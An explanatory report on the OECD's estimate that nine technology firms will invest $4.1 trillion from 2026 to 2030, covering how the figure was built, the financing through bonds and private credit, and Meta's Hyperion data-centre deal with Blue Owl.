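# The OECD's estimate that nine technology firms will invest $4.1 trillion by 2030

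## What the OECD said, and the finance needed to follow it

In March 2026 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with 38 member countries, estimated that nine large technology firms would spend $4.1 trillion on capital expenditure from 2026 to 2030. Capital expenditure (capex) is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. The estimate appears in the OECD's *Global Debt Report 2026*, a yearly survey of government and company borrowing, because the OECD doubted that the firms could cover so much spending from their own cash. It expected bond markets to supply about $1.2 trillion, according to its list of key figures.

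The $4.1 trillion is a sum of forecasts by financial analysts, and nobody has promised to spend it. The report's chapter on company borrowing, *Corporate debt market outlook in a transforming world* (OECD, 2026), bases the calculation on "consensus estimates", the averages of the forecasts that analysts publish about a company. The OECD worded this more loosely in the executive summary, which says the nine companies themselves "have forecasted" the spending, and in its press release (OECD, 2026), which says they "have projected" it. The chapter is the better guide because it explains the method.

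The $4.1 trillion includes everything the nine firms build or buy for long-term use, not just AI spending, so an Amazon warehouse counts as well as a data centre full of AI chips. Some press coverage missed this. Business Today's *AI expansion to drive surge in corporate borrowing reshaping global debt markets* (2026), for example, presented the whole amount as money for AI infrastructure and related technologies.

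The OECD noted that all non-financial companies in the United States together spent just over $3 trillion on capital expenditure in 2025. The nine firms' $4.1 trillion is spread over five years, so it averages about $820 billion a year, which is still more than a quarter of what all those American companies spent in 2025.

### The OECD and its debt report

The OECD says it began with 20 founding members in 1960. According to its *Members and partners*, ambassadors from the member countries sit on a Council that oversees the organisation's work, and governments use its data and analysis to make policy. The OECD does not lend to companies or supervise banks, so its estimate binds nobody. China is a "Key Partner", not a member, but the report's company data are global and two of the nine firms are Chinese.

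The 2026 edition of the OECD's Global Debt Report is the third. It has one chapter on government borrowing, one on company debt and one on the investors who hold the bonds. The report excludes bonds issued by regional and local governments and by supranational bodies such as the World Bank. Carl Magnus Magnusson, an OECD economist, prepared the company chapter with three colleagues.

The OECD (2026) scheduled the release for Wednesday 4 March, to be presented by its Secretary-General, Mathias Cormann, and its director for financial and enterprise affairs, Carmine Di Noia. It advertised four findings in advance, including the effect of AI investment on company debt. The data run to the end of 2025 (OECD, 2026), and a revised version of the report followed later in March, so the estimate predates nearly everything the firms announced during 2026.

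Di Noia gave the reasons for the report in its opening editorial. Debt markets looked calm, with prices moving less than before and companies paying close to the smallest premium on record over what governments pay to borrow. He thought the calm hid changes that could cause trouble suddenly. Governments with growing needs and companies paying for the expansion of AI still had a lot of borrowing to do. Central banks had also been cutting their bond holdings, which left more of the market to investors who care about price and who sometimes buy with borrowed money. He said he hoped to give policymakers the knowledge to keep the markets resilient.

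### The nine firms

The OECD calls the nine firms "hyperscalers", a trade word for companies that run very large data centres. It does not list them in the main text, but its notes to the charts identify them:

- Alphabet, the parent of Google
- Amazon
- Apple
- IBM
- Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram
- Microsoft
- Oracle, which sells databases and cloud computing
- Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer and cloud company
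- Tencent, the Chinese owner of the messaging service WeChat

The OECD's group is broader than the word "hyperscaler" usually suggests. Apple makes most of its money from devices, and IBM is a small cloud provider next to Amazon or Microsoft. The rating agency S&P follows six American companies, which the Chinese business reporter 冀 (2026) lists in *当科技巨头成为“影子银行”* as Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX. All but SpaceX are on the OECD's list. OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop AI models and rent much of their computing power from the larger firms, are in neither group. Totals for "hyperscaler" spending can therefore differ greatly even when they are based on the same figures for each company.

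### Paying for a data centre

A firm that wants a data centre can use its own cash, sell new shares or borrow.

A firm can fund this investment with its own cash only if it has enough free cash flow or savings. The OECD defines free cash flow as the cash from a firm's operations minus its capex. If a company takes in $100 billion from its operations in a year and spends $60 billion on capex, its free cash flow is $40 billion, which it can save, pay out to shareholders or use to repay debt. If it doubles its capex to $120 billion, its free cash flow falls to minus $20 billion, and it has to cover the shortfall from savings or outside investors. The change may not show up in reported profit, because accountants spread the cost of a building or a chip over the years in which the firm expects to use it, whereas free cash flow falls when the firm pays the bill.

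Amazon, for example, had free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion over the twelve months to 30 September 2026, according to a report on the company's results. A firm may also borrow when its free cash flow is positive, because dividends and share buybacks come out of that cash and managers often prefer to keep a reserve.

A firm that sells new shares never has to repay the money, but the buyers get a share of its future earnings, which leaves the existing owners with a smaller share. If it borrows instead, it must repay the loan with fixed interest, and it owes the same amount whether its data centre is very profitable or half empty.

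Large companies borrow mainly in three forms. A bond is a tradable promise to repay, which the company sells to many investors and they can sell on to others. A syndicated loan is a single loan that several banks make together, so that none carries the whole risk. Private credit means loans from investment funds and similar lenders outside the banks and the public bond markets. Borrowers usually pay more for private credit but can negotiate terms to suit an unusual project. Private credit funds managed $1.8 trillion in June 2025, according to the OECD. Of that, 28%, or roughly $500 billion, was money that investors had committed but the funds had not yet used.

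One data centre may use all three forms of finance over time. Banks typically finance the construction, mostly with syndicated loans, and private credit funds often lend more on top. When the building is finished and a tenant is paying rent, the owner often replaces those loans with bonds secured by the building and its rent, or with bonds sold privately to a few large investors. A single deal can also combine these forms. In October 2025 Meta announced a joint venture with funds affiliated with Blue Owl Capital, a private capital firm, to develop a data centre campus. The Blue Owl side raised most of its contribution by privately selling $27 billion of bonds.

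### How a bond works

Among forms of debt, the OECD concentrated on bonds. In a hypothetical example, a firm sells $1 billion of bonds in 2016 with a maturity of ten years, meaning that it must repay the $1 billion in 2026. Ten-year government bonds yield 2% at the time, but investors want 3% from the firm because it might fail. The firm therefore pays a coupon, the fixed yearly interest, of $30 million. The extra percentage point is the credit spread, which traders would quote as 100 basis points, a basis point being a hundredth of a percentage point.

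In 2026 the bonds fall due. The firm has other uses for its cash, so it refinances by selling $1 billion of new ten-year bonds to repay the old holders. Government bonds now yield 4.2%. Investors are less worried about the company than they were and ask for a spread of only 80 basis points, which makes a coupon of 5%, or $50 million a year. The interest bill is two thirds higher than it was on the old bonds, even though the spread is smaller.

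Many real borrowers are in roughly this position. Credit spreads were near historical lows when the OECD wrote, but 65% of the investment-grade bonds that non-financial companies must repay between 2026 and 2028 carry interest of 4% or less. The OECD expected companies to refinance this older debt at a higher cost. Investment-grade debt is debt that rating agencies judge to have a fairly low risk of default, which S&P and Fitch rate from AAA down to BBB-. The OECD described the nine hyperscalers as predominantly highly profitable and highly rated.

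If the firm in the example also borrows the full $2 billion cost of a new data centre, it sells $3 billion of bonds in 2026 instead of $1 billion. Its gross issuance, the total it has to find buyers for that year, is $3 billion. Its net issuance, the amount added to the debt investors hold, is $2 billion, because the other $1 billion only replaces old debt.

Spreads keep moving after the sale. If investors begin to worry about the company and its spread widens from 80 to 130 basis points, the coupon on the bonds it has already sold stays at 5%. The bondholders lose money, because a buyer who can get 5.5% elsewhere for the same risk will pay only about $962 for a bond with a face value of $1,000 and ten years left. The company pays more the next time it borrows, an extra $5 million a year for every $1 billion. A company that sells bonds once a decade can often wait for a better moment, but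 one that needs new money every few months to keep building has much less choice.

### The size of the market

At the end of 2025, companies around the world owed $36.4 trillion in bonds and $23.1 trillion in syndicated loans, which the OECD adds together for a total of $59.5 trillion. This total excludes private credit. The bond figure is also slightly incomplete because it excludes bonds with an original maturity of a year or less and convertible bonds, which holders can exchange for shares.

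Companies borrowed $13.7 trillion in 2025, split almost evenly between bonds and syndicated loans. Adjusted for inflation, this was the highest amount on record, above the OECD's figure of $13.5 trillion for 2021, when firms borrowed at very low interest rates to get through the pandemic.

The record $13.7 trillion is a gross figure. Much of the new borrowing replaced old debt, and the total that companies owed stayed at around $60 trillion. Net issuance of investment-grade bonds was $768 billion in 2025, and financial companies such as banks accounted for about half of that. So investors worldwide added roughly $380 billion of investment-grade bonds from non-financial companies to their holdings that year. That figure is more useful than the $13.7 trillion for judging how much new debt a few technology firms could sell.

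Outstanding bonds divide the same way. Financial companies owe more than half of the $36.4 trillion, and non-financial companies owe the other $17.2 trillion. The non-financial part matters most here because it includes the nine firms and the OECD measured their expected bond sales against it. If the firms sold $1.2 trillion of bonds by 2030, that would equal about 7% of what non-financial companies owed bondholders at the end of 2025. The full $4.1 trillion would equal about 24%, although nobody expects bonds to pay for all of it.

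The firms will compete with other borrowers for investors' money. Power companies, chip makers and builders also need funds for the AI expansion, and the OECD expected many of them to sell more bonds. Governments borrow much more than any of these. Companies owe only about a third of the world's $109 trillion in government and company bonds, and the OECD projected that its member governments would sell a record $18 trillion of bonds in 2026, up from $12 trillion in 2022.

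## Up to the end of 2025: from paying in cash to borrowing

For about two decades, most technology companies paid for their growth out of their earnings. They spent mainly on software and research and needed few buildings or machines. According to the OECD, the median technology firm spent 2.2% of its sales on buildings and equipment (capex) in 2024. That was the lowest share of any industry, as it had been every year since 2003. The share was higher in the early 2000s, when firms were building telecommunications networks and an earlier generation of data centres.

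Low capex left these companies with a lot of cash. The OECD measured this by dividing free cash flow, the cash left after capex, by capex. A firm with a ratio of one could therefore double its capex without borrowing. Technology firms have consistently had one of the highest ratios of any industry, and the nine hyperscalers were well above the technology average.

### What AI data centres changed

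AI data centres cost much more to build and equip than earlier ones. The economist Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, attributed this to the chips. A rack of ordinary servers draws 5 to 10 kilowatts, but a rack of AI chips can draw 80 to 120 or more, so it needs liquid cooling and much heavier electrical equipment. He estimated that a 200-megawatt campus, which uses as much electricity as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes, costs about $8.2 billion. Of this, $5.6 billion is for chips and other computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the buildings and $0.4 billion for the power connections.

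In 2025 most of the nine firms spent a far larger share of their sales on capex than their historical averages. The OECD found that for some firms this share had risen more than tenfold and exceeded that of the utilities sector, which has to build power stations and grids. Free cash flow fell relative to capex, and some of the firms took on more debt relative to their size. The OECD still considered their debt broadly manageable because they had started with so little.

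Meta's revenue, for example, grew 22% in 2025, to $201 billion, according to Meta (2026). That year the original cost of its property and equipment rose 42%, from $165 billion to $234 billion, according to edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure*, an extract from the company's accounts. The $69 billion increase equals about a third of Meta's revenue, or about fifteen times the median technology firm's 2.2%. The increase is only a rough guide to capex, since it includes some leased assets and subtracts any assets Meta sold or scrapped.

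Meta made an operating profit of $83 billion, but it also had to find cash for taxes and payments to shareholders. It had $51 billion of unfinished construction on its books, almost twice as much as a year earlier. In *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, concluded that the expected spending would require such firms to shift from operating cash flow to debt.

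### The bond sales of 2025

That shift had already begun in 2025, when the nine firms sold $122 billion of bonds. This was the most on record, even after adjusting for inflation, and more than three times their yearly average since 2000. It equalled 45% of all bonds sold by technology firms worldwide that year. The OECD found that the firms sold $88 billion of these bonds within 54 days towards the end of the year. That is about $1.6 billion a day, compared with roughly $0.1 billion a day over the rest of 2025.

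The largest sale was Meta's, which raised $30 billion in late October. It was the biggest sale of investment-grade bonds in the United States since the drug company Pfizer raised $31 billion two years earlier, according to GlobalCapital's *Bond Deals of the Year*. Meta split the sale into six bonds, from a five-year bond paying 4.2% to a forty-year bond paying 5.75%, and it does not have to repay $11 billion until 2055 or later. Meta had no trouble finding lenders. Investors placed orders for $125 billion, a record at the time, according to TwentyFour Asset Management's *Oracle clears the supply cloud with record demand*. That figure overstates how much they would have bought, because investors often ask for more bonds than they expect to receive.

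Alphabet raised $17.5 billion in the United States on a Monday and €6 billion in Europe that Thursday, according to GlobalCapital's *This is not what peak corporate bonds looks like*. Meta's sale and Alphabet's dollar sale together made up nearly two fifths of the nine firms' total for the year.

The $122 billion was no more than 15% of the investment-grade bonds that American non-financial companies sold in 2025. The OECD saw no market-wide friction from this borrowing, although measures of credit risk for some individual firms moved sharply.

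The total also leaves out much borrowing, because the OECD counted only bonds that the nine firms sold in their own names. Miller's *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms, LLC* (2026), a legal filing for two non-profit groups, includes a Wall Street Journal article from November 2025 on some of the biggest deals outside that count. In one, more than 30 banks agreed to lend $38 billion to build data centres in Texas and Wisconsin. The developer, Vantage Data Centers, is the borrower, Oracle has signed a 15-year lease, and OpenAI will use the computers. The interest rate is about 6.4%, almost two percentage points more than the yield on Oracle's comparable bonds. The article also covers Meta's venture with Blue Owl Capital, the OECD's own example of such borrowing.

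### Who owns what in Meta's venture with Blue Owl

The venture is building Hyperion, a data centre campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana. S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject* puts its capacity at 2.064 gigawatts, about ten times that of the campus in Van Nieuwerburgh's example. Meta started the project alone, through a subsidiary called Laidley. In October 2025 it moved Laidley into the joint venture and sold most of the venture to funds that Blue Owl manages.

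The deal relies on special purpose vehicles (SPVs), separate legal entities that each exist to hold an asset or a debt. The vehicle that sold the bonds is "bankruptcy remote", which means that its assets should stay out of reach of Blue Owl's other creditors if Blue Owl fails. The Alliance for Affordable Energy's *Louisiana Data Centers* (2026), a critical report from a consumer group, sets out the ownership using S&P's documents:

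| Entity | Owner | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Laidley | Project Beignet Holdings | Owns the campus and rents it out |
| Project Beignet Holdings | Beignet Investor (80%) and Meta (20%) | Is the joint venture |
| Beignet Investor | Blue Owl funds, through Beignet Pledgor | Sold the bonds and owes the debt |
| Pelican Leap | Meta | Rents the campus |

Meta holds its 20% through another subsidiary, Iris Crossing. Beignet Investor is only the vehicle for Blue Owl's 80% share, though The Wall Street Journal and Miller both mistakenly call it the joint venture. The distinction matters because Beignet Investor alone owes the bond debt, and Meta owns no part of that company.

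Beignet Investor sold $27.3 billion of bonds privately to a group of investors. Meta raised more, $30 billion, by selling bonds in its own name the same month, and Verizon's $49 billion sale of 2013 held the record for the largest corporate bond sale until March 2026, according to IFR's *Amazon makes market history with largest corporate bond sale ever* (2026). The Alliance for Affordable Energy calls Beignet's the largest corporate bond in history, which could be true only if it means a single bond rather than a sale split into several.

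### Why the published sums do not seem to add up

According to the OECD, the Blue Owl funds provided $23 billion and Meta's subsidiary $6 billion, for total funding of roughly $29 billion. But the OECD said Blue Owl's contribution came mainly from a $27 billion bond sale, so Blue Owl's side seems to have borrowed $4 billion more than it put in.

The likely explanation is that Beignet Investor raised more than it promised to the joint venture. Bloomberg's *Meta, Blue Owl Seal $30 Billion Private Capital Deal for AI* (2025) reported that Morgan Stanley had arranged over $27 billion of debt and about $2.5 billion of equity for the vehicle, or nearly $30 billion in total. If $23 billion goes to the joint venture, about $7 billion is left over.

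Beignet Investor needs money of its own because it owes interest from the start, while Meta pays no rent until the campus opens in 2029. At the bonds' 6.58% interest rate, a debt of $27.3 billion costs about $1.8 billion a year. *Study*, by the investment newsletter findvalue23, gives 1 June 2029 as the start of the leases, so the interest before then comes to about $6.5 billion. That would account for nearly all of the gap, and fees and reserves could easily account for the rest, though this is an inference from the totals.

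The cost of developing the campus will also be $27 billion, according to Meta (2025). The owners agreed to share that cost in proportion to their stakes, which would mean about $21.6 billion for Blue Owl's side and $5.4 billion for Meta. The OECD's $23 billion and $6 billion are in almost the same proportion but add up to $2 billion more. Neither Meta's announcement nor the OECD explains the difference, which may be an allowance for cost overruns.

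According to Meta's announcement, Blue Owl's funds also paid about $7 billion in cash into the joint venture at the start, while Meta put in land and unfinished buildings and took out about $3 billion. Meta had apparently put in more than its 20% share required, and the payment to Meta brought the stakes back to the agreed split. Meta gave this explanation for a similar payment in 2026, when it used the same structure with the investment firm BlackRock for a data centre in El Paso, Texas. The $7 billion presumably counts towards Blue Owl's $23 billion and is separate from the money for interest. Much of the $7 billion must have come from the bonds, since the funds invested only $2.5 billion to $3 billion of their own.

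The $27 billion development cost covers buildings, power, cooling and network connections, but not the computers. Van Nieuwerburgh's prices give a similar figure for a campus of this size, about $26.8 billion. At the same prices, the computing equipment would cost about another $58 billion, which the venture's budget does not include. So even a deal designed to move a data centre off Meta's books could leave the company with most of the capex.

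### How Meta's rent supports the bonds

Once the campus opens, Pelican Leap will pay rent to Laidley. Laidley will cover running costs such as electricity and pass the rest through the joint venture to Beignet Investor, which will pay the bondholders. Beignet Investor will repay the bonds gradually, like a mortgage, between 2029 and 2049.

Meta has committed to about $12.3 billion of rent for the first four years, an average of $3.1 billion a year, according to filings quoted in Moody's *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026). If Beignet Investor repaid its debt in equal yearly instalments over twenty years, it would need about $2.5 billion a year. The rent is therefore roughly enough to service the bonds, though there may not be much left after running costs and Meta's own 20% share.

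But Meta has promised to stay only until 2033. It can then leave or renew for four years at a time, up to a total of twenty years. The rent for the first four years would cover less than half of what Beignet Investor borrowed, and nobody would lend for 24 years on that promise alone.

Meta therefore added a residual value guarantee, a promise to pay the shortfall if the campus is later worth less than an agreed sum. The guarantee applies only if Meta ends a lease or declines to renew it. The agreed sum starts at about $28 billion and falls over time, which is broadly what one would expect because the debt shrinks too. For example, if Meta left in 2037, when the agreed sum had fallen to $20 billion (an invented figure), and the campus was worth $8 billion, Meta would owe $12 billion. If the campus was worth $21 billion, Meta would owe nothing.

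The OECD's "up to USD 28 billion" is therefore an extreme case, in which Meta leaves at the first opportunity and the campus is worthless. Even then, Meta would probably pay somewhat less, because the agreed sum will have started to fall by 2033.

The guarantee lasts for the first 16 years of operation, four years less than the bonds, but this probably doesn't leave a gap. Meta can leave only after 4, 8, 12 or 16 years, and if it renews on the last of these dates, it owes rent until the bonds mature.

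If Meta left, the owners would try to sell the campus. According to the Wall Street Journal article in Miller's filing, the proceeds would go first to the bondholders and then to Blue Owl. Meta would cover any shortfall on the bonds and on Blue Owl's investment, including a modest profit for Blue Owl. The energy consultant Catherine Kunkel, whose testimony is also in the filing, quoted S&P's judgement that the guarantee would repay the remaining debt "in most plausible cases". S&P saw the main risk to the deal as Meta deciding it no longer needed the campus and leaving before 2049.

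### Why Meta chose a more expensive way to borrow

Meta will pay a lot for using a different legal structure, since it could have borrowed the money more cheaply itself. The Wall Street Journal compared the 6.58% on Beignet Investor's bonds with a yield of about 5.5% on similar bonds from Meta. Van Nieuwerburgh estimated that the difference would add more than $5 billion in interest over the life of the debt, which Meta will pay through its rent. His figure may be a little high, since equal instalments from 2029 would make the extra cost $4 billion to $5 billion.

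In return, Meta kept $27 billion of debt off its balance sheet in the same month that its own bond sale roughly doubled its borrowing. Van Nieuwerburgh thought the main benefit was to Meta's share price. Investors value Meta like a fast-growing software company and might value it less highly if it looked like an owner of heavy infrastructure. He argued that protecting this valuation was worth far more than the extra interest. This is plausible for a company of Meta's size, but he did not estimate how far the shares would have fallen.

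The structure also lets Meta leave when each four-year lease ends. Moody's noted that the main equipment in a data centre lasts only four to six years, so a tenant renewing a lease also has to decide whether to buy new chips. Few companies can be sure in 2025 how much computing power they will want in 2037. The short leases let Meta put off committing that far ahead, although the guarantee could make leaving very expensive.

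American accounting rules make the arrangement possible. A company counts the rent for a renewal period as a liability only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Moody's takes to mean a likelihood above 70%. It records an expected payment under this kind of guarantee only if the lease will probably end. If Meta thinks it will probably renew but is not reasonably certain, it records neither the later rent nor the guarantee. At the end of 2025 Meta judged payments under the guarantee "not probable" and recorded no liability for them.

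Van Nieuwerburgh objected that one of the two liabilities is certain to arise. This is slightly overstated, since Meta would owe nothing if it left and the campus had kept its value. But Meta would be most likely to leave in a slump, when AI data centres would also be most likely to lose value. Meta's accounts record neither liability, so they are a poor guide to what it may have to pay. Moody's said it might adjust Meta's debt upwards when assessing the company.

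To keep the joint venture's assets and debts out of its own accounts, Meta also had to show that it did not control the venture. This is an awkward argument for a company that manages the construction, runs the property and is the only tenant. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026) reported that Meta's auditor, EY, accepted the accounting treatment but flagged it as a "critical audit matter", a label for especially difficult judgements.

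The guarantee leaves Meta with much of the loss if the campus falls in value, which is hard to reconcile with the Alliance for Affordable Energy's claim that the deal passes most of the economic risk to Blue Owl and its investors. The group makes a stronger case about electricity customers. The utility Entergy is building three gas power plants for the campus under a 15-year contract, but Meta can leave after four years. Miller argued that other customers could end up paying for unneeded plants and asked Louisiana's utility regulator to investigate the financing, but the regulator refused.

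### What the lenders got

The bonds paid an unusually high interest rate for their rating. S&P rated them A+, one notch below Meta itself, but Fortune's *Meta's $27 billion bet turns AI compute into Wall Street's hottest new* (2025) pointed out that their yield was closer to that of "junk" bonds, which are rated below investment grade. Some of the extra yield probably compensated investors for the bonds' complexity. S&P was the only agency to rate them, and investors had little experience with anything similar.

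Their protection comes mostly from Meta. Bloomberg's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reported that the guarantee helped set off a bidding war among lenders. Meta also carries much of the construction risk. findvalue23 reported that it must pay rent even if the campus is late, and must cover costs that exceed the budget by more than 5%. The lenders' claim on the campus itself is weaker. The DESK's *Meta taps BlackRock for latest giant data centre* reported that S&P gave the El Paso bonds the same A+ rating, a notch below Meta's, because lenders had no direct claim on the asset.

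So a buyer of these bonds is relying mainly on Meta's ability to pay over 24 years, in return for a yield about one percentage point higher than on Meta's own bonds. This is a good trade if Meta's finances stay strong. But a collapse in demand for AI could reduce the value of the campus and weaken Meta at the same time, so bondholders would depend more on the guarantee when Meta was less able to honour it.

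The asset manager Pimco bought $18 billion of the bonds and BlackRock bought more than $3 billion, together over three quarters of the issue. Funds that serve ordinary savers hold many of the bonds. The Alliance for Affordable Energy counted 384 funds among the holders.

Blue Owl's funds take more risk than the bondholders, who are paid first. The funds put up less than a tenth of the money that Beignet Investor raised, so even a small profit on the campus could give them a high return. Alexey Teplukhin, a managing director at Blue Owl, described the aim as "a fixed-income risk with an equity-like return".

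### The growth of private credit

The OECD cited Hyperion as an example of how the distinction between bonds and private credit was becoming less clear. It thought AI required more money than private credit funds could supply alone.

Even so, their lending to AI companies grew quickly. AI-related private credit deals reached $59 billion in 2025, nearly seven times the 2024 figure and $17 billion more than in 2022, the next-highest year. The total value of all private credit deals rose from $97 billion to $174 billion over the year, and AI's share rose from 9% to 34%, so AI companies accounted for about two thirds of the increase. The OECD found that the growth came from larger deals rather than more deals, so one or two very large transactions could raise or lower the total a lot.

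The figures come from the data company Preqin and cover only companies it classifies as AI businesses. They may therefore miss some loans to data centre owners and power suppliers, and they include borrowers much riskier than the nine hyperscalers. The Wall Street Journal article describes one such case from late 2025. Elon Musk's AI company xAI needed $18 billion of chips for a data centre in Tennessee, and the investment firm Valor Equity Partners set up a vehicle to buy chips and rent them to xAI. Valor hoped to raise up to $7.5 billion from shareholders and $12.5 billion from lenders, who would receive 10.5% interest and be repaid within five years.

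## March 2026: how the $4.1 trillion was calculated

The OECD took consensus estimates of each of the nine firms' capex for every year from 2026 to 2030 from the databases of financial data companies, and added them together. It had to make one adjustment because four of the firms do not keep their accounts by calendar year, and another because it had no 2030 forecast for three firms.

### Fitting the forecasts together

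Alibaba, Apple, Microsoft and Oracle have fiscal years that don't end in December, and analysts forecast their capex by fiscal year. To convert these forecasts to calendar years, the OECD assumed that each firm spreads its spending evenly over the months of its fiscal year.

The OECD's example is a firm whose fiscal year ends in September, as Apple's does. Such a firm's fiscal 2026 runs from October 2025 to September 2026, so nine of its twelve months fall in calendar 2026. The last three months of calendar 2026 belong to fiscal 2027. If analysts expect capex of $12 billion in fiscal 2026 and $16 billion in fiscal 2027 (both invented figures), the estimate for calendar 2026 is 9/12 of the $12 billion ($9 billion) plus 3/12 of the $16 billion ($4 billion), or $13 billion.

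The assumption is slightly wrong because a fast-growing firm spends more in the later months of its fiscal year. This hardly affects the five-year total. Fiscal 2027 to fiscal 2030 fall entirely within the five calendar years, so their spending is counted in full however the OECD divides it. Errors can come only from the partial fiscal years at either end.

Converting fiscal years to calendar years matters especially for Microsoft, whose fiscal year ends in June. S&P Global (2026) reported that analysts expected Microsoft's capex to double from $65 billion in fiscal 2025 to $130 billion in fiscal 2027. At that rate, starting the count six months early would replace half a year of high spending with half a year of much lower spending.

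For Alibaba, Apple and Tencent, which had no 2030 forecasts, the OECD assumed that capex would stay at its 2029 level. If their spending grows in 2030, the total is slightly too low. The four largest spenders account for $3.5 trillion of the $4.1 trillion, which leaves about $600 billion for the other five firms, or an average of $120 billion a year. Even if Alibaba, Apple and Tencent accounted for all of that, a 10% rise in 2030 would add only about $12 billion. The missing forecasts matter more because they suggest that few analysts look that far ahead, so the 2030 averages for the other six firms may rest on a handful of opinions.

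The four largest spenders are almost certainly Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. They are forecast to spend an average of $175 billion a year each, against $24 billion for each of the other five. The total therefore depends mostly on analysts' forecasts for these four. A 10% error in those forecasts would change the total by $350 billion, more than half of what the other five firms are expected to spend together.

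The firms did not supply the five-year total, although the loose wording of the OECD's executive summary suggests they did. The capital spending plans they announce with their results usually cover only the current year, as those of Alphabet, Amazon and Meta did in early 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

### What the nine firms' capex includes

The forecasts cover each firm's whole business, not just AI. Amazon, for example, publishes how much of its capex goes to its cloud unit, AWS. According to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025), AWS accounted for $53.3 billion of Amazon's $83.9 billion in 2024, or 64%. The remaining $30.6 billion went to the rest of the company, which runs warehouses and a delivery network. AWS also runs ordinary websites and databases for its customers, so even its share was not all for AI.

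Amazon is probably an extreme case. Synergy Research Group's *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX* (2025) found that data centres accounted for the vast majority of capex at the operators it tracks. The OECD did not estimate how much of the $4.1 trillion was for AI, but the share is likely to be high.

### What it leaves out

The total probably understates worldwide AI spending, because many companies outside the nine are also spending heavily. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) made this criticism of the usual hyperscaler totals, which omit private companies and most of Asia. The OECD's total includes Alibaba and Tencent, but it omits OpenAI and Anthropic, both private in March 2026, and Elon Musk's xAI. It also omits specialist data centre operators such as CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. Moody's counts CoreWeave among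 the six largest hyperscalers, according to Fortune (2026).

Leaving out OpenAI and Anthropic makes less difference than their prominence suggests. If OpenAI rents computers in a data centre that Microsoft built, Microsoft's capex includes the cost of building it. The total excludes the investment only when the owner is also outside the nine. For instance, Vantage bears the cost of the buildings in its $38 billion project for Oracle and OpenAI, so that cost is not in the $4.1 trillion, although any chips that Oracle buys for them would count.

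Leasing can therefore take a data centre out of the total. Under an ordinary lease, the tenant pays rent as a running cost and records no capex, which is much of the attraction. Patkar, Tyler and colleagues (2025), in the Morgan Stanley report *Bridging a $1.5tr Data Center Financing Gap*, noted that a hyperscaler can lease a data centre without using extra cash or taking on debt to build it. Meta leases its Hyperion campus this way, though the computers it buys for the campus would be capex.

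The OECD's notes do not mention finance leases, so it is unclear whether the $4.1 trillion includes them. A finance lease is so long or so complete that accountants treat the tenant as having bought the asset with a loan. The asset goes on the tenant's balance sheet, but the tenant pays no purchase price in cash, so capex taken from its cash flow statement excludes the asset. LongPort's *More intense than the Internet bubble!* reported an argument that ordinary capex figures understate the AI build-out for this reason. If analysts include finance leases for some firms and not for others, the $4.1 trillion mixes two definitions.

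By August 2026, the six firms Moody's follows had more than $1.2 trillion in data centre lease commitments, which Fortune reported separately from their capex. These commitments cover many years of rent, and in some cases electricity and services, so they cannot simply be added to capex. But a firm that leases a campus instead of building one can reduce its capex without reducing the computing power it uses.

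### The comparison with American companies

The $4.1 trillion is about 36% more than all non-financial companies in the United States spent on capex in 2025, according to the OECD's executive summary, or 35% more, according to its press release (OECD, 2026). The difference is probably due to rounding, because a US total of $3.01 trillion would give 36% and $3.04 trillion would give 35%.

Both percentages are easy to misread because they compare five years of spending by the nine firms with one year of spending by American companies. If American companies kept investing at their 2025 rate, they would spend more than $15 trillion over the same five years, and the nine firms' $4.1 trillion would equal about 27% of that.

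Even the 27% is not a share of American investment, because Alibaba and Tencent are Chinese and the American firms build data centres in many countries. S&P Global (2026) offers a better comparison, using the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American listed companies. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle accounted for 13% of those companies' capex in 2020 and 30% in 2025, and analysts expected them to reach 52% by 2028. So the OECD was right that a few firms are coming to dominate investment, though its comparison makes them look five times larger than they are.

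According to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, hyperscalers spent $97 billion in 2020 and $416 billion in 2025, for a total of about $1.2 trillion over those six years. The OECD's total implies $820 billion a year, roughly twice what such firms spent in 2025, though Vanguard's group may differ slightly from the OECD's.

### Two other estimates that the OECD cites

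The OECD also quoted two larger studies of the AI build-out, by Morgan Stanley and the consulting firm McKinsey. They measure different things, and adding their figures to the $4.1 trillion would count much of the same spending two or three times.

Morgan Stanley's figure is $2.9 trillion for 2025 to 2028. The OECD took it from a podcast, *How Credit Markets Could Finance AI’s Trillion Dollar Gap* (Tirupattur and Patkar, 2025), but the calculation is in the report by Patkar and colleagues. They expected the electrical capacity of the world's data centres to grow from 56 gigawatts in 2023 to 188 gigawatts in 2028, and multiplied each year's new capacity by the cost per megawatt. In the United States in 2028, for example, they expected about 17,000 megawatts of new AI capacity at $12 million each, which comes to $204 billion, excluding chips.

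The $2.9 trillion covers every data centre in the world, whoever pays for it. About $1.6 trillion is for chips and servers and $1.3 trillion for land, buildings, cooling and similar costs. Patkar and colleagues left out power plants and grid connections, which they thought would cost at least another $300 billion. The OECD described the $2.9 trillion as the requirement for "AI-related infrastructure", but only about $2.5 trillion of it is for AI, and the rest is for conventional computing.

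McKinsey's *The cost of compute* estimates that AI data centres will need $5.2 trillion of investment by 2030, and other data centres another $1.5 trillion. It assumes the world will add 125 gigawatts of AI capacity between 2025 and 2030. If demand is weaker and only 78 gigawatts are added, the cost for AI data centres falls to $3.7 trillion. If 205 gigawatts are added, it rises to $7.9 trillion. Unlike Morgan Stanley, McKinsey included power generation. It also allowed for replacing AI chips every four years, according to the notes to MUFG's *Projected 5 Year AI CapEx Spend Larger than Most Global Economies* (2025).

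| | OECD | Patkar and colleagues | McKinsey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | $4.1 trillion | $2.9 trillion | $5.2 trillion |
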